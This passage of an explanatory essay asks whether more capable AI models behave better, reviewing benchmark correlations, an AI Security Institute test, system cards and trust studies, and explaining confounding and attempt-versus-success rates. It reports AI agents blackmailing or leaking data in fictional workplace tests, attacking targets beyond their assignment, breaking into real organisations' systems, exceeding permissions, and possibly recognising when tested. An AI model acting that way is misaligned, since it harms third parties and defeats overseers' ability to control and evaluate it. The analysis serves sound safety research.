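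The results are evidence that training a model to reason can make it cooperate less. Developers have since replaced nearly all these models, so the results do not show how current models would play.

### Evidence from 2026

*HEARSAYBENCH* (October 2026) compares 15 more recent models on scenarios about human rights in people's lives, with separate scores for capability and for avoiding physical and social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but 0.09 lower on average for avoiding harm. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability, but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. These comparisons are useful because each is between models from the same company, which probably trains them in similar ways.

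In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional workplace scenarios like Anthropic's (the rank correlation between knowledge and avoiding these acts was −0.44). With 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, so the first figure probably overstated how badly capable models behaved.

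Wang and colleagues also show that correlations from a small set of models can easily be misleading. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless were more likely to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, about a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

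Their results on moral knowledge agree with the older ones. Models' ability to tell dangerous agent behaviour from harmless behaviour correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a general knowledge test. But the usual scoring method for this task favours "unsafe" answers so heavily that a program giving only that answer would have beaten five of the 21 models.

### Telling willingness from skill

Some tests count how often a model completes a harmful act. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on one by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In a simulated computer network, the institute checked whether models would, without being asked, attack targets outside their assignment by tampering with software those targets relied on. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for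 the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off for Astra, so its figure does not apply to the product that customers use.

It is tempting to conclude that Astra was almost five times as willing to do wrong. But a model completes an attack only if it tries and succeeds, so

completion rate = attempt rate × success rate among attempts.

Suppose Sol tried in 63 per cent of runs and succeeded in a tenth of those, which would give its completion rate of 6.3 per cent. Astra's result could then have several explanations. All the figures in this table except the completion rates are invented.

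| | Tries | Succeeds when it tries | Completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 10% | 6.3% |
| Astra, if less willing | 36.5% | 80% | 29.2% |
| Astra, if equally willing | 63% | 46% | about 29% |
| Astra, if more willing | 97% | 30% | about 29% |

A more capable model could therefore complete more attacks even if it were better behaved. Astra completed the attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, so it must have tried in at least that many, which is worrying whatever Sol did. Testers could compare the two models' willingness by reporting attempts separately from completions or by making the attack so easy that nearly every attempt succeeds.

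How often a model completes an attack matters more to the company under attack than the model's motive. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests of hacking skill. Earlier models might have been just as willing to do this but unable to, so the incidents are better evidence that models have become more dangerous than that they have become less moral.

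Lack of skill can also look like good behaviour. Wang and colleagues used the AgentHarm test, which rates a model as safer if it completes less of a harmful task, whether it refuses or fails. The safest of the 18 models on this test was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest. It scored 30 per cent on a difficult four-option multiple-choice science test, where guessing would score about 25, so some of its safety rating may have come from failing at harmful tasks rather than refusing them.

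### Models that are better behaved and more dangerous

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic said the model was the best-aligned it had released by nearly every measure it had. "Aligned" here means, roughly, behaving as its developers intend. Yet Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide. Clients may be in more danger with an expert than with a novice, because they hire the expert for harder climbs. Similarly, people give a capable model more difficult work, more access and less supervision, so its rarer mistakes can do more damage. If the company is right, models can behave better while the expected harm from them grows.

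A company that assesses its own product has an interest in a favourable result, although admitting that the product poses a record risk does little to serve that interest. More seriously, a company can measure only the behaviour its tests reveal, and a more capable model may be better at recognising when it is being tested.

Newer AI models do not always behave better than earlier ones, even at a company with a large safety programme. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

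Decisions like this are good for the public but distort the evidence. Suppose a company trains three weak models and three strong ones, and one in each group misbehaves. The company releases all the weak models, because even the one that misbehaves can do little damage, but withholds the strong one that misbehaves. Outside researchers then find that a third of the weak models misbehave and none of the strong ones do, a correlation produced entirely by the company's release policy.

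### What safety training does to the comparison

Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so either could explain any improvement in behavior. The example of poverty and theft in the town of 100 adults has the same confounding problem.

In a hypothetical example, a company's older, weaker model with little safety training misbehaves in 40 per cent of tests, and its newer, stronger model with a lot of safety training misbehaves in 10 per cent. At least three explanations fit both figures. They differ only in their predictions for two models that the company never released, shown in the two middle columns of the table.

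| Explanation | Weak model, little training | Weak model, much training | Strong model, little training | Strong model, much training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability improves conduct | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Safety training improves conduct | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Training works better on strong models, which are worse without it | 40% | 30% | 50% | 10% |

Comparing models with and without safety training, at several levels of capability, would therefore be much more informative than comparing finished products again. If more capable models behaved better even without safety training, that would be the best evidence yet for the optimists. The third explanation would support them only partly, because it implies that intelligence helps models learn good conduct when people try to teach it but does harm when nobody tries.

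There is some evidence on how training affects behaviour when capability stays roughly the same. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) starts from a fairly small model that had learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm. More than 90 per cent of its responses to the safety tests were unsafe. The researchers then trained versions of it on different ethical outlooks. The version trained to be virtuous was the safest, and the one trained to be subordinate was the least safe. Those trained to consider consequences or follow duties fell in between, with no clear difference between them.

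All four versions began as the same model, so differences in capability are unlikely to explain the ranking. The experiment supports the view that training matters a great deal, but distinguishing the second explanation in the table from the third would require repeating it with larger models.

It is also hard to say what would count as a model without moral training. A model that has only learned to predict text often gives no usable answer to a question, which is why Takemoto mostly tested models with further training. A model trained only to be helpful has still learned a value, which is to do as it is told. Even the text a model learns from contains many passages praising kindness and condemning cruelty. The cleanest comparison available would hold the training text and helpfulness training constant and vary only capability and safety training.

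Takemoto tried to control for the confounding by adding each model's release date to the analysis, since later models presumably benefit from better training methods. The date made no difference once size was included. But 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and two companies can release models on the same day after very different amounts of safety training.

### How capability affects people's trust

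Most people who use an AI model know little about its safety training, but they quickly notice how clever it seems. Myers and Everett found that participants inferred good motives from intelligence. In one of their studies, participants who read that an AI had become far more intelligent trusted it about one standard deviation more than before. The same change in a man barely affected their trust in him.

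In their last study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people what a sudden increase in intelligence would change. On average, participants expected an AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so they were not simply naive about AI. Both expectations can be reasonable if trust includes relying on competence, as when a patient trusts a surgeon. But participants who expected the agent's motives to improve more also trusted it more, and greater intelligence alone is poor evidence about motives.

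Myers and Everett suggest that, for now, people may be roughly right to trust clever models, but for the wrong reason. Someone who trusts a model because it is clever has no reason to be more cautious about an equally clever model whose developer left out the safety training.
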